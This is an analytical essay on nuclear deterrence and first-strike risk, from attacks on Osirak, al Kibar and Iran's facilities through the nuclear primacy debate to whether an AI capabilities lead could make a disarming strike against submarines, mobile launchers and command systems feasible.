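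### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programs are a narrower set of cases that comes closer to the question about technology. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically what made such attacks more likely.

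Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three factors made a state more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear program. These were an earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and conflicting foreign-policy interests. The link with earlier conflict was strong (estimated coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). In 2020 another team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code and got the same result, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether they classified the cases correctly.

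Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or of international condemnation kept states from attacking. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the finding concerns conventional retaliation only. Fuhrmann and Kreps also grouped attacks that a government only considered with those it carried out, so a government that planned a raid and then called it off out of fear can look undeterred in their data.

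Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, gives examples of states that feared the consequences of attacking a nuclear program. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because officials expected international condemnation. The United States considered bombing North Korean nuclear plants in 1994 but held back partly because of the likely military consequences, as Kennedy and Johnson had with China.

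#### Iraq, 1981

In 1977 Israel first suggested to Iran that they jointly attack Iraq's nuclear facilities, and Iran declined. After Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor but did little damage. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors were monitoring it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

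Osirak was an attractive target because so much of the programme depended on one building. Analysts still disagree about how much the raid achieved in the long run. Iraq later worked on enriching uranium at other sites, and in the 1991 war American bombers missed some facilities because the United States did not know where they were or even that they existed.

#### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al Kibar. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or public justification would have caused a severe reaction. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it began operating. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Syria bulldozed the ruins.

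As in Iraq, Syria's programme had one main facility and was still far from producing a bomb. Bush was reluctant to attack it, although he had invaded Iraq four years earlier. By 2007 he gave more weight to the political consequences, even of a raid he considered militarily simple.

#### Iran, 2025

Iran's programme was much harder to destroy. More than a decade before the attack, Fuhrmann listed six sites that a raid would probably have to hit, and put its chance of success well below that of a raid on a single reactor.

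Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, attacking nuclear plants and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran had enriched some uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, but the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States were acting on what Iran might soon be able to do, much as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict.

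Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel before a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal did not prevent that conventional retaliation.

#### Targets without a bomb

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States attacked their nuclear programmes. In each case the attackers had much stronger air forces. These attacks were attempts by leading states to keep others from catching up, so they provide little evidence of what a state that was behind would do.

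At least one state has attacked a nuclear site in a country that already had the bomb. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility, and missed by a wide margin. Iraq was already under attack from an American-led coalition, and a few inaccurate missiles could not have disarmed Israel, so this was not a serious attempt at a preventive or disarming strike. It does show that having nuclear weapons does not prevent every conventional attack on a country's nuclear sites.

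### Why the record cannot settle the question

Governments may have avoided attacking nuclear-armed states because they feared retaliation, but they may also have lost their reason to attack. A raid meant to keep a country from getting its first bomb has no purpose once the country has one, even if nobody fears a nuclear reply. North Korea is a partial test, because its arsenal kept growing after its first nuclear test in 2006, which gave the United States a continuing reason to stop it. The United States did not attack, but it had also held back in 1994, when North Korea could threaten heavy conventional damage.

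Successful threats are missing from the data too. Debs and Monteiro suggest that expecting an attack can stop a government from ever starting a nuclear programme. In that case, its enemy has nothing to bomb and researchers have no attack to record. The attacks on record come disproportionately from disputes in which the threat failed, either because the target thought it could hide its work or because it was willing to take the risk.

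There are also very few nuclear rivalries. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, but many of them, such as Britain and France, have no serious quarrel.

| Rivalry | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | since 1949 | 77 |
| United States and China | since 1964 | 62 |
| Soviet Union and China | 1964–1989 | 25 |
| India and Pakistan | since 1998 | 28 |
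| India and China | since 1998 | 28 |
| United States and North Korea | since 2006 | 20 |

That is 240 years of rivalry without a nuclear first strike. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level. Here this allows a risk of up to 1.25 percent a year in each rivalry, or about 22 percent over twenty years. The real risk may be far lower, but the absence of an attack cannot prove it. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats each year as a separate test, and a quiet year in one rivalry is weak evidence about a crisis in another.

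In most of those years, neither side thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Soviet leaders worried about this in the early 1980s, and China had reason to worry for as long as its arsenal was small. If one side had this fear in 30 of the 240 years, the absence of a first strike in those 30 years would be consistent with a risk of almost 10 percent a year.

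## 1991–2022: better sensors, accurate weapons and new doubts about retaliation

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles, combined with missile defences, would one day take away their ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 before the United States had built such a combination. Russia inherited a huge arsenal it could not afford to maintain in full, while American weapons, sensors and computers kept improving. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike.

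If they were right, Russia and China were losing their second-strike capability to a richer rival with better technology. The two governments' responses are probably the best recent evidence of how states in that position behave.

### Better aim, better sensors and fewer targets

Submarine missiles used to be too inaccurate to destroy silos. Lieber and Press estimated, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive the 1985 warheads and about two would survive the later ones. Submarines can also fire from much closer to their targets than missile fields in North Dakota can, so the victim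 has less time to react.

Mobile missiles remained harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile launchers. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, collected many more kinds of signals, and could process the data and pass them to commanders much faster.

The number of targets had also fallen. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared the two countries' reductions between 1990 and 2006 in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006).

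| Reduction, 1990–2006 | Soviet Union, then Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 58% | 50% |
| Strategic bombers | 52% | 67% |
| Missile submarines | 80% | 58% |

Podvig used these figures to argue that both countries were shedding absurdly large Cold War arsenals, and that the cuts were not a sign of Russian decay. That is a fair point about motives, but a disarming strike is easier against a country with fewer weapons, and the remaining American weapons were more accurate.

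### A modelled surprise attack on Russia

Lieber and Press tested their claim with a simple model of a nuclear exchange. They chose Russia as the target because it was the hardest case. In the model, the United States attacked without warning while Russian forces were at their normal peacetime readiness, with most or all of the submarines in port, the mobile missiles in their garages and the bombers at two bases. A gap in Russia's radar coverage to the east would let missiles from American submarines in the Pacific arrive with little or no warning.

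Under these assumptions, Russia would probably lose every weapon that could reach the United States. The result depended on surprise. Lieber and Press wrote that an attack on a Russian force already on alert would probably still fail.

Podvig's most important objection was that Soviet and Russian planners had never expected an attack out of the blue. They had always assumed that a period of tension would come first, giving them time to disperse their missiles and ready their command system. He also doubted that the mobile missiles stayed in their garages. Russia might have as few as 150 land-based missiles by the end of the decade, about half of them mobile, and there was some evidence that up to a quarter of the mobile ones were meant to be in the field at any time. That would leave an attacker about 19 to find. Lieber and Press replied that, according to experts they had interviewed, there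 were times when none were out, but neither side had firm evidence.

Podvig also thought the gap in Russia's radar coverage was too narrow to hide an attack on the whole country. Lieber and Press answered that stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles could hit the targets in western Russia, and that Russian leaders did not trust their warning system enough to launch missiles based on its alerts.

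But the two sides mostly agreed on the main point. Press accepted that a surprise attack in peacetime was extremely unlikely. He thought a force that was vulnerable in peacetime was dangerous because its owner would have to ready it in a crisis, and he worried more about China than Russia. If the United States and China came close to war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders would feel great pressure to disperse their mobile missiles and fuel the others. American officers might think China was preparing to attack and be tempted to strike first. Conventional American air strikes on Chinese radars and command centres would add to the danger, because Beijing would see them as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

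As in the strike-threshold calculation, the lag makes the leading state more likely to strike than the weaker one. Here the weaker state's precautions add to the danger, because they make the leading state think an attack is more likely.

Other critics questioned whether primacy mattered at all. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), the political scientist Jeffrey Lantis pointed out that American superiority had not persuaded Iran or North Korea to give up their nuclear programmes, or stopped China from modernising its army. These cases are weak tests because Iran and China had little reason to expect an American nuclear attack over such disputes. They therefore show little about what a vulnerable state would concede in a crisis that might become nuclear. Press believed that the United States had gained a good deal from its nuclear superiority in the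 1950s.

In the same exchange, Tom Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter, because he couldn't imagine a dispute over which the United States would accept the loss of a major city. China had kept a far smaller arsenal than the United States since the 1960s, and by his figures only about 30 of its weapons had intercontinental range. Sauer therefore predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap. Press predicted that Russia would respond with restraint and China would respond vigorously.

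Safranchuk (2006) writes in *Beyond MAD* that commentators in Russia quickly dismissed the argument's substance and then speculated about why anyone had published it. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister, complained in the *Financial Times* that the argument was dangerous punditry. Press replied that he was only the messenger, and that it was American weapons programmes that would push Russia and China to strengthen their forces.

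### How the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles

Most analysts thought mobile weapons would keep deterrence safe even if silos became vulnerable. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, challenged this with evidence from the Cold War. They began with a mistake from the 1950s, when most strategists at RAND believed the United States could not attack Soviet bomber bases because it did not know where they were. In fact, American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had combined their reports with wartime German photographs and information from spy flights. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, wrote that his colleagues had sometimes looked like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences.

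The United States then learned to follow Soviet missile submarines. Sound travels fast in warm water near the surface, slows as the water gets colder, and speeds up again at greater depth because of the pressure. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, so they can stay in that layer for very long distances with little loss. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), to exploit this. With enough computing to remove background noise, SOSUS could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away.

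SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to direct aircraft and quiet American submarines to the right area. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close to the United States. American submarines waited for them there and sometimes followed one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

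The Soviet Union later built longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay closer to home. Long and Green's evidence shows that a fleet can be vulnerable for years while outsiders consider it safe, and the Soviet response shows that a country can sometimes recover from that vulnerability.

Mobile land-based missiles appeared only late in the Cold War. The United States tried to find them by intercepting their communications, and later also used satellites and drones. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a research project of the late 1980s, was meant to use AI to turn reconnaissance reports into targeting plans for stealth bombers.

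Long and Green claimed only that American intelligence was much better than most experts believed. They did not say whether a first strike would have worked at any particular time, because finding weapons is only part of destroying them. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but noted that their judgements often relied on words such as "likely" and "could have". That caution is reasonable, since the United States never had to find all the missiles at once while their crews were trying to hide them.

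### Hiders and seekers

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, extended the argument to arsenals in general. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argued that greater accuracy was defeating hardening, that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, and that arms reductions had left fewer targets to destroy. They concluded that further cuts could be dangerous, and expected countries that lagged in the new technologies to resist such cuts. They thought powerful states should still be able to protect their forces, but that poorer states with few weapons would struggle.

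Data processing mattered as much as the sensors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compares this processing with that of companies such as Uber, which sends cars to the parts of a city where it expects customers. A military could similarly concentrate its search where missiles are likely to be, for instance during an exercise or after a tip from a spy, and send drones or aircraft there.

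Information about a mobile missile's location goes out of date quickly. Suppose a missile truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys trucks within 5 kilometres, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 16 warheads for a single truck. If a weapon can strike within three minutes of the last sighting, the truck can move only 2 kilometres and one warhead is enough. These numbers are invented, and roads would limit where the truck could go, but the example shows why an attacker has to track the truck almost continuously.

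A country hiding its weapons can also use new technology. It can build decoys, move its weapons more often, stop transmitting, or jam and blind the sensors. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Russian and Chinese submarines may be easier to find, because undersea geography strongly affects who can hide (Cote 2019). Stefanick (2025) goes further, arguing that the technologies for tracking submarines also help to protect them, and that protection will probably improve faster than the threat over the next 20 years. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* judges that technology in this period did not yet threaten the warheads on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers.

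Even a favorable model result might not persuade a leader to attack. In the example with 200 silos, each silo has only a 1 percent chance of surviving two modern warheads, but the chance that none survives is only about 13 percent (0.99^200). The attack also depends on five assumptions: that the enemy gets no warning, that all the submarines are in port or under watch, that the mobile missiles have not moved, that the weapons work as they did in tests, and that enemy commanders do not launch in time. If any one of these is wrong, the attacker might lose several cities. If a planner is 90 percent sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 59 percent.

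The weaker state's leaders may worry about a 59 percent chance of losing everything, even though no sensible American president would attack with those odds. Doubt about whether an attack would succeed can therefore restrain the state that is ahead while still pushing the weaker state to act.

### What Russia did

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and left in June 2002. Its new defences were too small to stop a full Russian attack, but they revived the Soviet worry that defences might stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike.

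In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide of a nuclear-powered underwater drone, then called Status-6 and later renamed Poseidon. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the drone as a giant torpedo with a very large warhead and a range of up to 10,000 kilometres. A submarine would release it in the Arctic, and it would steer itself past American defences to the coast.

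Such a weapon avoids missile defences. It would be little use in a disarming strike, because at 100 kilometres an hour it would take 60 hours to travel 6,000 kilometres. Geist and Lohn think it was probably meant as a last-ditch way to retaliate, although many in the West saw it as a doomsday machine. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented it along with a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a manoeuvring glide vehicle called Avangard and a heavy missile called Sarmat. He linked the new weapons to the American withdrawal from the treaty.

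Russia's Sarmat missile is a more worrying response. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. According to Geist and Lohn, it changed this plan because it feared that the United States would learn to find the mobile missiles. Like the American MX, Sarmat carries many warheads and sits in a silo, which makes it both suited to a first strike and a valuable target for one. Russia planned to protect the silos with a defence system called Mozyr, designed to make incoming warheads explode a short distance away. Geist and Lohn thought Russia was in effect preparing to launch its missiles during an American attack rather than after it.

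### What China did

For decades China kept a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles. In 2021 independent researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found that China was building about 300 missile silos in three fields in its northern and western deserts. The US Defense Department estimated the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 400 warheads in 2022. It also reported that China was building early-warning radars and satellites and moving towards the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Russia had said in 2019 that it was helping with the warning system.

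The silos were easy to find, which illustrates how much sensors had improved, but their number can protect the force. Outsiders cannot easily tell which silos are empty, so an attacker would have to hit them all. Aiming two warheads at each would take 600, when the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) had predicted such behaviour in general terms, arguing that better tracking causes arms races because states can offset it by building more weapons.

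The Chinese build-up fits Press's forecast much better than Sauer's, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the silos appeared about fifteen years after the forecast and Chinese leaders may also have wanted the status of a great nuclear power or more freedom to act against Taiwan. Podvig had warned that armed forces and weapons makers like to justify programmes they already want by pointing to a rival's.

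### Which responses made war less likely

Neither Russia nor China is known to have considered attacking the United States before the American lead grew. Both built weapons instead, as the Soviet Union had after 1962. But some of their choices made an accidental war more likely.

| Response | Effect on the rival's reason to strike first | Risk of war by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| More mobile missiles and submarines | Reduces it, if they stay hidden | Low in peacetime, but dispersal in a crisis can look threatening |
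| Many more silos | Reduces it by adding targets | Low, unless commanders plan to launch early |
| Poseidon | Reduces it slightly | Uncertain, because the drone steers itself |
| Sarmat in silos | Increases it, since each missile carries many warheads | High if its safety depends on early launch |
| Better early warning | Reduces it by making surprise harder | Lower if leaders use it to rule out false alarms |
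| Launching on warning | Reduces it, if the rival believes it | High |

Launching on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. A state that can do this reliably does not need its silos to survive an attack, so a rival gains little by targeting them. But leaders have only minutes to decide, and a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983 could lead them to start a nuclear war.

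Better sensors could therefore bring risks as well as benefits. In a draft cited by Lieber and Press, Podvig argued that improving Russia's early-warning network might raise the risk of catastrophe. Russian leaders who distrusted their sensors were unlikely to launch on a warning from them, but might act on a false alarm from a better system. The safest combination is probably good warning and a force that can survive an attack without it, since leaders then lose little by waiting to see whether an attack is real.

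### The first studies of artificial intelligence

In May and June 2017 RAND held three workshops, with 15 to 19 participants each, on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. The participants included nuclear specialists and AI researchers. Geist and Lohn, who reported the results, concentrated on systems that would be much better than those of 2017 but still make mistakes. They set aside superintelligence because it would make the world unrecognisable and most AI experts did not consider it imminent.

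The participants disagreed about whether such systems could find hidden missiles. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought they could. Another group included a leading expert on neural networks that generate convincing fakes. It argued that an opponent could fool almost any system that learns from data, so a state could hide its launchers by feeding the enemy's AI misleading images or signals. In the last workshop, officials and analysts suggested attacking the sensors and communications the AI would depend on.

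Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system that did not work could still be destabilising if rivals believed that it might. They added that a nearly effective capability could be more dangerous than one that already worked. Their workshops collected informed opinion and did not measure or test this danger. But their reasoning fits the earlier record, in which Soviet leaders reacted to an American missile defence that did not exist.

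They were especially concerned about AI that guided conventional weapons, because a threat to destroy nuclear missiles without using nuclear weapons is easier to believe. A government facing that threat might give in, fire its missiles before it lost them, retaliate after a partly successful attack, or launch by accident in the confusion. The United States wanted to track the mobile missiles of small nuclear powers such as North Korea, but Russia and China feared that it would later use the same technology against them.

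Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, were more doubtful that AI would soon make a disarming strike possible, because the attacker would need to find and follow the launchers in real time. They also warned that a weaker state that fears for its ability to retaliate is more likely to accept risky automation in its own nuclear forces. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders reportedly considered a system that would launch their surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with Moscow. They seem to have chosen Perimetr, a version that passed the launch decision to officers in a bunker.

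## 2023–2026: whether advanced AI could defeat a survivable nuclear force

Geist and Lohn had set superintelligence aside in 2018, but by 2024 some people in the AI industry expected it within a few years. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence. According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), he claimed that superintelligent AI would use better sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them.

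Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think that if Aschenbrenner is right, the first country with such AI could soon be the only nuclear power and dictate terms to the rest. But they are unsure that he is right, because nuclear warheads and missiles can work with 1950s technology, nobody can directly hack a weapon that has no network connection, and seawater limits what any sensor can detect. They warn that people often underrate what AI might do, and almost as often imagine that it can do anything.

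### The argument from cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case that requires neither superintelligence nor tiny drones. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists six things an attacker would have to do: keep the enemy from launching on warning; destroy the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and silos; shoot down any missiles that survive; and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept all this out of reach, and that AI could make it affordable.

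He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor needed to stop it costs 10 million, the defence loses any spending contest, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars and the missile's price stayed the same.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, describes a scenario between 2032 and 2038 in which either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The leading country's AI systems do almost all routine office work and most programming, and its defence industry uses them wherever it can. The paper treats Russia only as a possible target, because it has no significant AI industry. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build what a disarming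 strike requires. The strike would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when most of the enemy's weapons are at known bases. The leading country might build in secret to keep that surprise, or build openly and hope that its rival gives in without a fight.

The weakest part of the argument is Pimpale's estimate of a roughly tenfold saving. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and the direct cost of what they sell 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free but changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper.

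Some of that is plausible, because production costs include engineers' pay and many parts are expensive only because companies make so few of them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. But Pimpale regards mass production as the main technical uncertainty in his scenario, because much of what factory staff know is not written down for an AI to learn.

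Pimpale also expects AI to improve missile guidance, which matters to his case mostly for political reasons. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks a very precise attack might kill tens of thousands, which leaders might find acceptable. Even if he is right about the deaths, smaller warheads would not reduce the retaliation from weapons the attacker misses.

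### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest target, and no country today can plausibly find all of another country's submarines. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors, filtering out ocean noise and steering underwater drones without human pilots.

The attacker would still need an enormous amount of equipment. Radar satellites might spot the slight wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellite lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or ice. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because satellites would reveal its position only occasionally. Magnetic detectors work only at close range. Chinese researchers built one in 2017 that could sense a submarine 6 kilometres away, but the magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range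 requires a detector eight times as sensitive.

Pimpale thinks that a country far enough ahead in AI could build such a system in two to four years. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more doubtful. They wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy pointed out that the search would cover tens of millions of square miles. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long or send messages far without revealing their position, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

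The defender can send its submarines deeper, slow them down or hide them under ice. It can also use decoys that broadcast recordings of a submarine, or lead a pursuing drone past friendly warships that will detect the drone. Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines near home, where they can guard them with their own underwater sensors. American submarines spread out across the open ocean, so China would have to search far more water, though it would meet less interference once it found one.

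Stefanick's forecast that protection will improve faster than detection over the next 20 years may be right about the technology in general. Pimpale responds that one side might get many years ahead of the other. He thinks a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years to build even with very advanced AI, so a defender caught by surprise would have to rely on tactics and decoys.

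### Finding mobile launchers

A missile truck is much easier to see than a submarine. The United States plans a 2028 launch for the first of a new group of radar satellites that track moving vehicles, and Pimpale thinks either superpower could build a constellation with continuous coverage without AI. AI would mainly process the images. The United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures that could train a system to recognise them.

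The defender's best countermeasures are cheap. Metal netting over a road blocks radar if the mesh is fine enough, and cloth on top blocks cameras. Dummy trucks force the attacker to follow and perhaps strike many more vehicles. Pimpale estimates that Russia or China could do all this within months. The attacker might then use lasers to detect exhaust drifting out of the covered roads, and the defender might seal them or switch to electric trucks. By that stage the launchers would be moving inside a fixed and very expensive shelter system, much like the one Carter proposed for the MX missile.

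In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down or blind the attacker's satellites and then move its launchers unseen. But an attack on satellites could look like the first move of a nuclear war, so it is a poor substitute for nets and decoys that are already in place.

Pimpale assumes that truck-mounted launchers would be in their garages during a surprise attack in peacetime. In 2006, Podvig disputed the same assumption about Russia. A country that began to fear for its submarines would also have good reason to keep more of its launchers on the road.

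### Disabling command and communications

Advances in software could have the most sudden effect. A government warned of an attack must assess the warning, decide what to do and send orders, and a cyberattack might delay any of these steps while missiles are on their way. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, as Anthropic's Mythos model has shown. Isolating a network from the internet does not protect it completely, since the Stuxnet worm got into isolated computers. Even so, Pimpale doubts that an attacker could simply hack a warning system, and expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying the people who rely on it.

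A cyberattack leaves the missiles intact, so the attacker would still need weapons to destroy them, and others to destroy satellites and radio transmitters, before the defender restored contact. The American command system alone has more than 150 separate parts, according to Lalwani, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. The attacker would also have to stay inside the defender's networks undetected for a long time. If the defender detected the intrusion, it could repair the flaw or conclude that an attack was coming.

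Cutting off the commanders may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has Perimetr, a system designed to allow retaliation even if its leadership has been killed. Goldstein and Salib expect a frightened government to go further, by giving more officers the authority to launch or building a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Either change would make an attack on communications less useful but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

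### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A good enough missile defence could protect an attacker from retaliation by a submarine it failed to destroy, but the United States is far from having one. It has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 percent of the warheads targeted, if each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. But the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and one surviving submarine could carry more than 100.

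President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system in January 2025, which he later named Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be working before he left office. Its designers have revived a 1980s plan, Brilliant Pebbles, to keep interceptors in orbit and hit missiles just after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. When Pimpale wrote in 2026, the project was still in development, and the government had not said how many interceptors it would put in space. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

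Pimpale's estimate is far lower because he assumes that AI and reusable rockets make everything cheaper. He proposes 100,000 orbiting interceptors of about 1,000 kilograms each.

| Assumption | Launch | Interceptors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's forecast: 100 dollars per kilogram, 100,000 dollars per interceptor | 10 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Present launch price (1,600 dollars per kilogram) and the 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation | 160 billion | 88–147 billion | about 250–310 billion |

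His total therefore depends on launch becoming 16 times cheaper and interceptors about 9 to 15 times cheaper. It also leaves out the cost of running the system and replacing satellites as they fall out of low orbit.

The number of interceptors may also be too low. Only those passing near a missile at launch can reach it, and each can be used only once. By Pimpale's figures, being sure of stopping one missile requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten from the same place requires 100,000. A submarine can carry up to 20 missiles and fire about one a minute, so stopping all 20 might require 200,000 interceptors.

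He would back these up with cheap ground-based interceptors, each carrying many small vehicles that steer into warheads, and lasers to help tell warheads from decoys. He thinks this ground layer could very likely stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. If each attempt had today's 55 percent chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts at every warhead would give about a 90 percent chance of stopping all 320. That would take 3,200 small vehicles, which a rich country might be able to afford. But if every warhead flew with nine decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, it would take 32,000.

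The other side could add missiles and decoys, attack the satellites or use gliding warheads that change course. It could also disguise its missile tests to mislead AI systems trained on data from them. Even Pimpale thinks no such defence could stop an intact arsenal. He expects that a defence against a weakened one would take three to five years to build, and that the country it threatens would see it being built.

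### Why near-certainty is hard

Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, and the chances are independent, it has only a 66 percent chance of destroying all eight (0.95⁸).

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all eight | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.4 |
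| 99% | 92% | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.008 |

However, the eight attacks may succeed or fail together if they all depend on the same tracking system. In the extreme case, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine also has a 95 percent chance of destroying all eight, but a 5 percent chance of destroying none and facing the whole fleet.

A break in communications could also affect all the submarines at once. Suppose that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of silencing all eight, and falls back on sinking them if that fails. Its chance of avoiding retaliation from them rises from 66 to about 97 percent. This treats silencing the submarines as success, but their crews would still have their missiles and perhaps standing orders to use them. The defender can reduce the danger by giving its submarines several kinds of radio, different software and unrelated patrol routes,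 so that one flaw does not affect them all.

An attacker would also need a way to know whether its chance of success against each submarine was 95 or 99 percent. By the 3/n rule of thumb for events that have not happened, it would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be fairly confident that its failure rate was below 1 percent. No country can run 300 trials against an enemy's submarines without the enemy noticing.

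### The case that deterrence survives

This problem of testing is central to Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Airline operators can learn how their complicated network behaves from millions of flights, but a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and happen only once. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. AI might improve the simulations, but without a real attack to compare them with, it would be very hard to tell whether they had become more accurate or more misleading.

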